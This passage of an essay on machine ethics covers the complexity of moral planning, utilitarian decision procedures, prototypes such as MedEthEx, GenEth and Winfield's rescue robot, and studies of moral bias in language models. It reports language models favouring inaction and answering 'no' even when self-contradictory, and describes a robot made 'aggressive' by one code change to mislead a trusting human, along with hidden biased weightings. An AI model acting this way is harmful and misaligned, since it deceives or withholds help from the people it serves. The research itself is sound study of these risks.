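If the variables in a network form a chain, each depending only on the one before, the machine can take a shortcut by working through them in order, and 40 yes-or-no variables take roughly 160 steps. But when many variables depend on many others, there may be no such shortcut. Exact inference is NP-hard when the network's shape is unrestricted, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve all such problems, though nobody has proved it.

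Approximate inference is also NP-hard when the network can have any shape. Stenseke mentions a fast approximate method for networks that contain no probabilities close to zero, but a hospital can't leave those out, since it has to account for risks such as a drug that kills one patient in 20,000.

Planning gets harder still when the machine can't see everything that matters. Suppose a nurse can't see whether a patient has an infection, but every hour she can check whether his temperature has gone up or down, and then either treat him or wait. A complete plan has to say what she will do after every possible series of readings. If she makes her first choice before any reading, three hours give her 7 decision points and 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. Six hours give her 63 decision points and about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ plans, more than the surgeon had with 20 actions.

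Good algorithms don't compare these plans one by one, but finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is still PSPACE-complete. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case, even with unlimited time.

Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter learns what a child is doing only by attending to that child, and the others may misbehave in the meantime. A ward with more patients than nurses has much the same problem. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is PSPACE-hard in general. Deciding whether the best schedule would achieve anything at all is just as hard, which rules out fast approximations with a guarantee.

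Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a stronger conclusion from a related result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Passamonti argues that, because of this, machines that learn their moral principles from examples can't reason about morality as humans do. But Turing's result only rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't prevent a machine from answering a particular moral question, or from giving its best answer so far when time runs out. Nobody has shown that people can solve Turing's problem either, and we don't usually think this makes them unfit to make moral decisions, such as who gets a hospital bed.

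### Hard in the worst case

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is reasonable if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every problem that could arise under a moral theory. But kindergarten staff manage to look after children, so it must be possible to handle some of these problems well enough without solving them perfectly.

The results describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, and a particular problem may be small. A surgeon with four possible actions has 64 plans to consider, few enough for a computer to list easily. The results also concern the worst cases, and many of the cases people meet are easier. Kidney exchange programmes, for instance, regularly solve a matching problem that is intractable in theory. Conversely, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for n actions counts as tractable, although it would need about 10³⁰ steps for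 only two actions.

People can't compare 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans either. Stenseke accepts this, and expects machines to do better than people at a range of tasks related to moral decisions. So his results refute the claim that a machine can always list everything, but not the weaker claim that it can find more of the good options than a doctor does.

The weaker claim needs different evidence, however. A machine that approximates examines only some of the possible plans, and somebody has to find out whether it selects well. Some algorithms come with a guarantee, for example that the chosen plan will achieve at least 90 percent of the best possible total. Stenseke prefers to study exact solutions partly because such a guarantee leaves open how close is close enough, and the answer might vary greatly from case to case.

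Two plans can also have similar scores without being similar in other ways. Suppose the best plan includes asking for the patient's consent and scores 100, while a plan that skips it saves time and scores 95. Either plan satisfies the 90 percent guarantee. The patient would care which one the algorithm returns, though an engineer might not.

Many programs have no guarantee, and we judge them by their results. The programs that play Go better than any human learned which moves are worth examining by playing a huge number of games, each with a clear winner. They don't examine every possible game. Stenseke notes that games suit this kind of learning because they are easy to represent and the rewards are easy to recognise, whereas a machine that learns by trial and error in real life might make catastrophic mistakes along the way.

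A machine can beat us at Go without listing everything, which is encouraging for people who want machines to make decisions. But it also means that the machine's skill doesn't come from listing everything. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a more useful framing, a formal framework for studying how much computation a moral problem demands of a finite agent, rather than treating morality as a fixed theory that the agent implements. Doctors and machines are both finite, so the hospital could ask which of them makes better use of the ten minutes available.

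### A doctor with a million options

Philosophers worried about the length of the list well before Stenseke applied complexity theory to it. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, considers Jill, a doctor who has three treatments for her patient. One will certainly cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which.

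Feldman assigns a value of 75 to the safe treatment, 100 to a complete cure and –100 to death. If the right act is the one that will actually have the best consequences, the doctor, Jill, ought to prescribe whichever risky treatment will cure the patient. On this view the safe treatment is certainly wrong, although any sensible doctor would choose it.

Many utilitarians therefore recommend maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted total that the hospital's program and the Andersons' formula calculate. If each risky treatment has a 50 percent chance of being the good one, its expected utility is 0, which is lower than the safe treatment's 75. This approach seems sensible and practical, since Jill can calculate expected utility from what she knows.

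Feldman thinks listing every action and its consequences is practical here only because the example is so simple. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs listed on an American website. Jill could prescribe any of them, in various doses, or any combination. Pairs of drugs alone give her about 288 million options.

For every option, Jill would need to list all the possible outcomes, and Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might turn out. In one outcome, the patient takes an aspirin, feels better, and is affectionate to his wife, and they have a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill would have to give this outcome a value and a probability, then do the same for thousands of others. Feldman doesn't think she has such numbers in her head, even if they only need to reflect her personal opinion. So this method, which utilitarians adopted because we know too little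 to use the original one, requires even more knowledge.

He adds that the arithmetic would take so long that the patient would be "dead and buried" before she finished. A computer solves only this part of the problem. With a million treatments and a thousand outcomes for each, it might do the billion multiplications in a second, but it would still need a value and a probability for each of the billion outcomes.

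Feldman allows that calculating can make sense when there are only a few treatments, their success rates and side effects are on record, and there is no hurry. He thinks such cases are rare. They are probably more common in a hospital with good records than in most of life, and they are where a calculating program is most likely to be useful.

### Comparing what things are worth to different people

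Even if the machine somehow had a complete list of outcomes, it would still have to add up what each outcome is worth to different people, which requires a common unit.

Economists often measure a person's utility by his choices between gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. Suppose P and Q, the two patients in the JEREMY example, both want the ward's only private room. Let staying on the ward count as 0 for each and going home tonight as 100. P would be just as happy with the room as with a 40 percent chance of going home, so the room is worth 40 to him. For Q the figure is 70 percent, so the room is worth 70.

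These numbers only measure how much each man wants the room relative to going home. If going home matters equally to both, Q should get the room, but if it matters twice as much to P, the room is worth 80 to P on Q's scale, and P should get it. P would choose the same gambles in either case, so a machine couldn't tell which case was true even after watching him choose for years.

Choices between gambles determine a person's utilities only up to a change of zero point and unit. If u describes the person's choices, so does a × u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Changing b adds the same amount to every action's total, so it doesn't affect what the machine should do, but changing a can reverse the answer.

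A programmer can avoid this problem by giving everybody the same range from 0 to 100. JEREMY does something similar by limiting everyone's scores to between –2 and 2. This is a natural way to give people equal weight, but it treats the worst outcome for a man with mild hay fever as equal to the worst outcome for a man with terminal cancer. Someone who thinks that is unfair needs a different scale, which they can't choose by calculation.

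People can roughly compare the needs of others. A nurse can see that a man with a broken hip needs painkillers more than his neighbour needs a better view, and a program could learn to make the same judgment. Where the difference is less obvious, hospitals can count something observable, such as survivors or years of life. This lets them add up outcomes across patients by ignoring how much each year is worth to the person who lives it.

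### How far ahead to look

Consequences have further consequences, so a machine that had to consider all of them would never finish. Colin Allen called this a "computational black hole" in 2002. Programmers therefore have to limit the calculation. They can cut it off after a certain time, or use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each year count for less than the year before.

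Suppose a drug will do a patient 5 units of good this year and 10 units of harm ten years from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later harm counts for only about 3.5 units, and the program recommends the drug. With a factor of 0.99, it counts for about 9, and the program recommends against it. The program predicts the same consequences in both cases, so a programmer who chooses 0.9 because it is a common default has made a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

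Looking further ahead raises a more general problem. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses it to argue against consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in steps. Some actions affect which people will exist. These actions typically have enormous effects that nobody can foresee, because each new person affects others and may have children, and so on for centuries. Many of our most important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones help bring such actions about. So the consequences we can foresee are, in the words of the notes, "a drop in the ocean".

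The hospital's decision fits this description. If A lives, A may have another child. The ambulance may also delay a stranger on his way home, so that he and his wife conceive a different child than they otherwise would have. That child may eventually have thousands of descendants, none of whom are in the program's table.

One reply is that we can ignore these effects because they cancel out. The stranger's child might become a tyrant, but the child he would otherwise have had would have been just as likely to become one. On this view, sending A to the other hospital is still better by 0.2 expected survivors than leaving A without a bed. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, similarly argues that large invisible stakes don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

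This is a good reason to arrange the transfer, but it changes what we can claim for the machine. Suppose the unforeseeable difference between the two options follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. The transfer then has a 50.008 percent chance of turning out better. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, a program that always arranges the transfer is right hardly more often than if it chose by coin flip, and the same is true of the best doctor in the world. Step 4, the claim that the machine picks right acts more reliably than people do, makes sense only if "right" means something like "best on the available evidence". The program can then be more reliable than the doctor, if it has good evidence and uses it well.

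The effects may not always cancel out. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished simple cases of cluelessness, in which we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to favour either option, from complex ones. In simple cases, she argued, we can treat the possibilities as equally likely. A policy of always giving beds to younger patients might be a complex case. It would probably lead to more births, which might make later generations richer or put more strain on the climate. We have some evidence for both effects but no good way of weighing it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Even if the distinction holds, the program's designers would have to choose a probability for each possibility, and the answer might depend more on that choice than on anything in the patients' records.

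Other philosophers deny that cluelessness is evidence against consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares cluelessness with scepticism about the external world. Even if we can't prove that tables exist when nobody is looking, they may still exist. Similarly, one act may be better than another even if nobody can ever find out which. This seems correct, but it doesn't help a machine that has to choose between the two acts.

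### What makes an act right and how to choose one

Dorsey's reply resembles an older and more general one. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that critics who object to act utilitarianism on practical grounds confuse an account of what makes acts right, now usually called a criterion of rightness, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Act utilitarianism could be a true account of what makes acts right even if trying to calculate the consequences of everything were a terrible way to live.

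Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, goes through several of these complaints. One is that a drowning man will die while you compare the benefits of saving him with those of leaving him in the water. Another is that calculating is itself a choice, so a strict calculator choosing between two acts must also consider a third, calculating, and a fourth, thinking about whether to calculate, and never reaches the end of the list.

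Richard Brandt raised another complaint, about what happens if everybody calculates. A Frenchman living in England during the war reasons that most people will obey the government's request to save fuel, so using a little extra gas to heat his own room will do no harm and make him more comfortable. If everybody in England reasons this way, they lose the war. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart admitted that in a society of only act utilitarians, each would need to know what the others were going to do before he could work out what to do himself.

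This problem is realistic for machines, because many organisations may buy the same one. Suppose two hospitals with full wards use the same program, and each copy calculates that the other hospital will probably have room. Each hospital then sends a patient to the other by ambulance.

Utilitarians usually answer such complaints by recommending rules of thumb, such as keeping promises and helping people in danger. Critics reply that you would still have to calculate whether to follow the rule this time. Bales thinks both sides wrongly assume that anyone who accepts the utilitarian criterion must also choose by estimating and comparing consequences. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* also separates the criterion from the method of choosing, and Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views that do so "indirect utilitarianism".

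Bales's distinction is a good defence of utilitarianism, since nothing in Stenseke's or Feldman's work shows that the best available act isn't the right one. But anyone who uses this defence admits that carrying out the utilitarian calculation may be a bad way to choose, and the machine was supposed to be qualified because it could carry out that calculation. A utilitarian who relies on the distinction therefore has less reason to think that listing actions and adding up their consequences qualifies a machine to make moral decisions.

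She might reply that people need rules of thumb because they are slow and biased, and that a machine could safely calculate much more often. She would be partly right. A program can avoid the endless list by stopping after a fixed time, and it can compare all 64 of the surgeon's plans much faster than a person can. But people also need rules of thumb because they don't know what will happen, and often the machine doesn't either. It probably does better by calculating for some kinds of decision and by following a rule for others, and somebody has to test which.

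Suppose the hospital does test the program, and finds that giving the bed to whoever is most likely to die without it saves more people than following the program's calculations. A utilitarian should then tell the hospital to follow that rule, which a clerk could apply by hand. If the program saves more people, she should recommend it, regardless of how many options it considered.

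## Programs and robots built to choose the right act

A machine that can combine many actions has too many possible plans to examine, but one that only has to choose between two actions, or thirty, can examine them all. Researchers have built programs and robots for choices of this size since the early 2000s. A working prototype shows that a method runs and gives the answers its builders wanted on the cases they tried, but not that those answers are right or that the method would work on cases the builders never thought of.

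### A patient who refuses treatment

MedEthEx, which Anderson and colleagues described in 2006, handles a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program considers three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: to avoid harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation, nobody is pressuring him, and pain, drugs or irrational fears aren't driving his choice. The worker answers questions about the case, and the program turns her answers into a score for each action on each duty, from –2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

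One case concerns a man with a very large but noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and his career has suffered. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor is convinced that the refusal comes from depression.

| Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try again | 0 | +2 | –1 |
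| Accept his refusal | 0 | –2 | +1 |

Trying again is four points better on doing good and two points worse on autonomy. MedEthEx applies a rule it learned from examples: the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some preventable harm or lose a large benefit. This refusal is not fully autonomous, and accepting it would lose a large benefit, so the program recommends trying again.

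Suppose the doctor decides instead that the man has thought it through and means what he says. Accepting his refusal now scores +2 on autonomy, and the program recommends leaving him alone, although nothing about the growth or the surgery has changed. As with JEREMY, the user has to make the hardest judgement herself, in this case whether the man is depressed.

Listing the actions is trivial for MedEthEx because its designers fixed them at two. It would never recommend a third, such as treating the depression first and asking about surgery later.

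### Learning the rule from four cases

The patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not. Accepting it may allow no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may lose no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit. That makes 18 possible cases (2 × 3 × 3). Anderson and colleagues gave the program four of them with the correct answers, which they took from the work of the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist.

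The program learned its rule by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. Each example pairs a better action with a worse one, and the same pair reversed serves as a wrong answer. The program started with a rule that accepted everything, then raised the minimum scores the rule requires until it rejected every wrong answer. If this also excluded a right answer, the program added another clause to the rule to cover it.

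MedEthEx ended up with four clauses, one for each example. Under the clause for the man with the growth, one action is preferable to another if it scores at least three points higher on doing good and at most two points lower on autonomy.

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores, much as JEREMY adds up pleasures. Two of the other training cases show why this can't work. In one, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting his refusal scores three points better on autonomy and four points worse on both harm and benefit, yet the ethicists say to accept it. For fixed weights to give the same answer, 3*a* must be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*, where *h*, *b* and *a* are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy.

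In the other case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Trying again is two points better on harm, two points better on benefit and two points worse on autonomy, and the ethicists say to try again. So 2*h* + 2*b* must be greater than 2*a*, and 4*h* + 4*b* must be greater than 4*a*. Together, the two cases would require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight. A rule with separate clauses avoids the problem because it can treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive.

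Anderson and colleagues credit their method with needing only four examples to cover the other 14 cases. But 12 of the 14 follow from the four examples by common sense, so this is less impressive than it sounds. If a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient will die, she should also accept one when he will only be ill for a week. Just two cases did not follow from the examples in this way. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and accepting it would allow harm without losing any benefit. The program's answer in both was to try again, and the ethicists agree.

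The rule itself may be the more useful result. The Andersons believe nobody had stated it explicitly before, and doctors can dispute it now that it is written down. They reused it in EthEl, their reminder system, where contacting a supervisor replaces trying again. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and EthEl adjusts the scores as the hours pass.

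### GenEth and the five ethicists

MedEthEx's designers chose its duties in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a more general program that builds the list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and enters cases one at a time, saying which features matter and which action is better. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, GenEth reports a contradiction. She then has to change one of the answers, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or score the existing features more finely. This could help ethicists find gaps in their own reasoning even if nobody ever let a machine act on the result.

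In GenEth's main example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. After six cases, GenEth produced a rule with five clauses, any one of which is enough to make one action better than the other. Under one clause, the better action is the one that does more to keep the car in its lane, and under another, it is the one that does more to prevent imminent harm to people.

Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves onto an empty verge. If the car takes control, it will stay in its lane and hit the child. Taking control is better under the rule's clause about lanes, but leaving the driver alone is better under its clause about harm. The rule contradicts itself here, even though it fits all six cases that GenEth learned from.

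Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything a driver might do, and they expect more cases to refine the rule. An ethicist could make GenEth correct the rule by entering the case of the child, but she would have to think of that case before the car encountered it.

To test the rules GenEth produced, Anderson and Anderson wrote 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in medication reminders, treatment refusal, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88 percent, matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

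About 60 percent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, so on those the test mainly measures whether other ethicists share the opinions of the people who trained the program. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and she agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 percent, and the one who disagreed most often matched it on 75 percent of the questions.

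The ethicists disagreed with GenEth most about the refusal of treatment, even though the Andersons had started with medical ethics partly because they thought ethicists agree more there than elsewhere. The Andersons suggest that agreement would rise if they reworded the questions to bring out the relevant features. It probably would, but they would then be telling the ethicists what matters.

The Andersons have become more willing to let machines handle some dangerous situations. Their rule against letting machines act where ethicists disagree used to exclude all life-and-death decisions. In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Susan Anderson made an exception for driverless cars, which she expects to kill fewer people than human drivers do. She would ask the public what the cars should do in a crash and adopt the majority's view. People would still choose the values, but the public would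 have a say in a matter the Andersons had previously reserved for ethicists.

### A robot that simulates its next moves

MedEthEx and GenEth work with scores that people enter. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu describe a robot they built that predicts for itself what its actions will lead to. Before the robot acts, a simulator they call a consequence engine tries out its possible next moves and passes on the results for scoring.

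In one example, a robot and a woman are both heading towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible moves, and each gets two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the woman, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

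If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous for her. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which is undesirable for both of them but keeps her out of the hole.

Adding the danger to the robot and the woman would give the same answer, since 4 + 4 is the lowest total in the table. But if the collision scored 6 for each of them, the total would be 12, against 10 for standing still, and a robot that counted both equally would let her fall. Under its actual rule, the robot would still save her, because it always puts her safety first. Most people would prefer that, even though the rule is not impartial between the two.

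For the experiment, Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect.

Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds ahead. Computing power limited it to that number, because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and so could cover only 300 simulated seconds in each half second. The researchers could not simulate moves to every part of the arena, so they laid a grid of 6 × 5 points over one square metre around the hole and A's destination. A machine like this considers every option on its list, but people have already limited the list to what the computer can handle.

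Robot A saved H in every run. It left its own route and drove close enough to H to trigger H's collision avoidance, which sent H off in a safe direction. A then continued to its destination. It had a good deal of help, since overhead cameras tracked both robots, the researchers gave it the hole's location, and its simulator modeled H as continuing in a straight line, which was nearly accurate.

Then the researchers added another robot in danger, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. They ran this version 33 times:

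| Outcome | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| A saved both | 3 |
| A saved one | 16 |
| A saved neither | 14 |

Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, writes that there was clearly time to save one robot. Videos of the 14 failures showed A start towards one robot, turn almost immediately towards the other, and lose so much time that both reached the hole. The engine recalculated everything every half second and kept no memory of its last result, so it did not take into account that a rescue was already under way. When A did save one, it was largely because small differences in timing or position had made one robot's danger show up first.

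Winfield's team could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2. They left it out partly because they thought ethicists should decide on the rule, and partly because they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. But resolving this deadlock doesn't require much ethical theory. If two people are in equal danger and there is time to save only one, almost any ethicist would accept saving either and object to saving neither.

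In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson said that a machine facing two closely matched duties could choose either when time runs out. For robot A, that deadline would have to come very early. A robot that chose at random at the start and kept to its choice would probably have saved somebody in nearly every run, with far less calculation.

The experiment doesn't show whether the robot is better or worse than a person, because no person attempted the same rescue. A lifeguard might also hesitate between two swimmers. The researchers don't claim that their robot is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* is similarly modest, saying that the robot takes into account one kind of moral consideration, consequences. That is a much weaker claim than that it can choose the right act all things considered.

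### Changing one line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed that little of such a robot's good behaviour depends on its ability to predict. They had two humanoid robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor, one right and one wrong, stood in for the cups. One robot played the human, who didn't know which place was right, and the other played her assistant, who did.

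The assistant had five options: do nothing, go to the left or right place, or point to the left or right place. About once a second, it inferred the human's destination from her direction of movement. It then predicted where both robots would end up under each option, assuming that she would always go where it pointed.

It then scored each outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give the formula in an earlier version of the paper. A player's score depends on *d*, her final distance in metres from the wrong place:

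*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(–10(*d* – 0.25)))

A player standing on the wrong place scores about 0.08, one a quarter of a metre away scores 0.5, and one a full metre away scores almost 1. The assistant calculates this score for the human and for itself, and a single line of code says what to do with the two scores:

| What the assistant maximises | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| The human's score | Points to the right place if she is heading for the wrong one |
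| Its own score | Goes to the right place itself, even if it blocks her way |
| Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong place if she is heading for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield call these the ethical, competitive and aggressive robots. All three list the same five options and make their predictions in the same way. The aggressive robot exploits the human's willingness to follow advice, the same willingness that makes the ethical robot useful. The researchers say this is hardly surprising, because helping somebody and harming her take much the same knowledge of what she wants and is about to do.

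A machine that calculates well may still be unfair. The competitive robot can list actions and predict and value their results as well as the ethical robot can, which satisfies steps 1 and 2 of the case for machine decision-makers, but it plainly fails step 3 because it does not weigh everyone alike. The ethical robot has no interest of its own only because a programmer left the robot's score out of one line of code.

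None of the three is impartial, either. The ethical robot ignores itself, which is harmless in a guessing game, but a care robot that never counted its own needs would soon run out of power and be unable to help anyone. Michael Anderson says in the 2021 interview that a robot has a duty to maintain itself so that it can carry out its other duties. An assistant that weighed both players equally would maximise the sum of their scores. That would take one more change to the same line, and somebody would have to decide that the change was right.

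In the hospital, the equivalent line might add A's chance of surviving to B's. A programmer could multiply the chances of privately insured patients by 1.1, and the program would still list transfers and predict survival as well as before. Its recommendations wouldn't change for most pairs of patients, so a doctor might not notice for a long time. Such a change is a more realistic worry than a robot that points to the wrong cup.

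Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong outside the laboratory. A manufacturer might build in something subtle to exploit its customers, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. A user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers might change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, but a determined hacker could steal the keys. The researchers conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

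They admit that hackers can also attack cars that have no ethical rules, but argue that explicit rules make the attack easier because so much of the car's behaviour depends on a few lines of code. They may be overestimating the difference, since someone who can rewrite a car's ethical rules can probably also interfere with its brakes. Keeping the rules in a few lines also has an advantage they don't discuss. An inspector can read the line that ranks the hospital's patients, find the 1.1 and ask who put it there. If the same preference were spread across millions of learned numbers, she would have to infer it from the program's decisions.

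### Beyond the laboratory

In 2017 Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two efforts to give real robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and their own. Other work was theoretical or ran in simulation.

The prototypes have not advanced much since. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 literature survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports that researchers generally test them in controlled environments, without the unexpected dilemmas of real life. It adds that almost all systems are built on the assumption that the user cannot influence the output, and that there is hardly any way to adapt them to a particular culture or society. The survey concentrates on philosophical arguments rather than on building machines, so it does not cover every recent system, but it gives no example of one that has been shown to work in ordinary use.

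The hospital could give its bed program a harder test than any of these machines has been given. It could run the program on several hundred past cases that weren't used to build it, with the outcomes hidden, and compare its choices with those of doctors who see the same records. Specialists from another hospital could judge the choices without knowing which came from the program. GenEth's test came closest to this, with about 11 new questions and five ethicists.

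## Tests of accuracy and impartiality in language models

MedEthEx compares two actions, and Winfield's robot compares about thirty. A language model has no list of actions to compare. It produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to patterns learned in training. If the doctor describes A and B to a chatbot, the reply may mention sending A to the other hospital, or set out five options and discuss each. But nothing in the process checks that these are the only options, or that the recommendation depends on the discussion.

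Step 1 of the case for machine decision-makers, that the machine lists every available action, is therefore false of language models. They might still produce enough good options and evaluate them well. Researchers test this mostly by asking the models questions and studying the answers.

### What counts as an accurate moral answer

Researchers have measured whether a model agrees with people, whether it gives the same answer when they reword the question, and whether it mentions the considerations that matter. They use these measures because no record of outcomes can settle a moral question such as which of two patients should get a hospital bed.

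*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* measures how closely models agree with people about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, for example more people or fewer, the young or the old, the fit or the unfit, and people of high or low status. Newer versions of a model did not necessarily agree more closely with people. It isn't obvious that they should, because if people tend to spare an executive over a homeless man, a model that copies them is accurate by this measure but not impartial.

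*Position* (2026) argues that existing tests mostly measure whether models reproduce human values, and that few measure whether models can identify the right moral principle and apply it correctly to a particular case. Comparing models with ethicists, as Anderson and Anderson did with GenEth, helps only where the ethicists agree.

Researchers can test a model for consistency without knowing the correct answers. If it recommends giving patient A the bed, and then recommends the opposite when the doctor rewords her question, at least one of its answers is wrong. But a consistent model can still be biased, for example by always favouring the insured patient.

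Some models do not even give the same answer to the same question. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models about two dilemmas, 1,000 times each. In one, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge.

| Question | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | o1-mini: yes | o1-mini: no |
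| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should I pull the lever? | 41.5% | 30.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Should I push the man? | 0.0% | 89.0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no clear answer or refused to reply. GPT-4o's advice about the lever depended partly on chance, while o1-mini would almost certainly have answered "yes".

One advantage of checking which considerations a model mentions is that people who disagree about who should get the bed can still agree that an answer should mention the doctor's promise. But a model can mention the promise and still give it far too little weight.

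### Saying no and doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a series of studies comparing models with people. In the first, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 questions, 13 of which were moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

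On these dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. They showed a stronger version of a human tendency that psychologists call omission bias, which is to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting.

The second study, with 474 more people, confirmed this result and found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while people were not. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call instead. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases in the models again, using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

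In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but neither appeared in the version that had learned only from text, before any chatbot training, or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Maier told Dolan that this training reflected "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

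The bias towards "no" is plainly a fault, since no moral theory recommends both leaving the call and staying on it. Omission bias is harder to judge. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and a doctor who is reluctant to intervene without a good reason may be wise. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people often do well by relying on biases and rules of thumb, so deciding which ones a model should keep is an ethical choice. But according to Dolan, the models favoured inaction even when acting wouldn't break a moral rule, so respect for moral rules can't fully explain their omission bias.

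### The same outcome, asked two ways

Cheung and colleagues tested omission bias with only 13 dilemmas. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 218 situations, each in two versions. In one situation, a deer is badly injured and your friend could kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, your friend is waiting for your instruction, and you decide whether to have him kill it. In the second, he is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop him.

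Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who wants the deer to live should answer "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
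| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Within each family, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini had the least, but it gave contradictory answers more often than Llama-3.1-70B because it so often answered "yes" to both questions. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made their answers more consistent, although part of the reduction sometimes came from a shift towards action bias.

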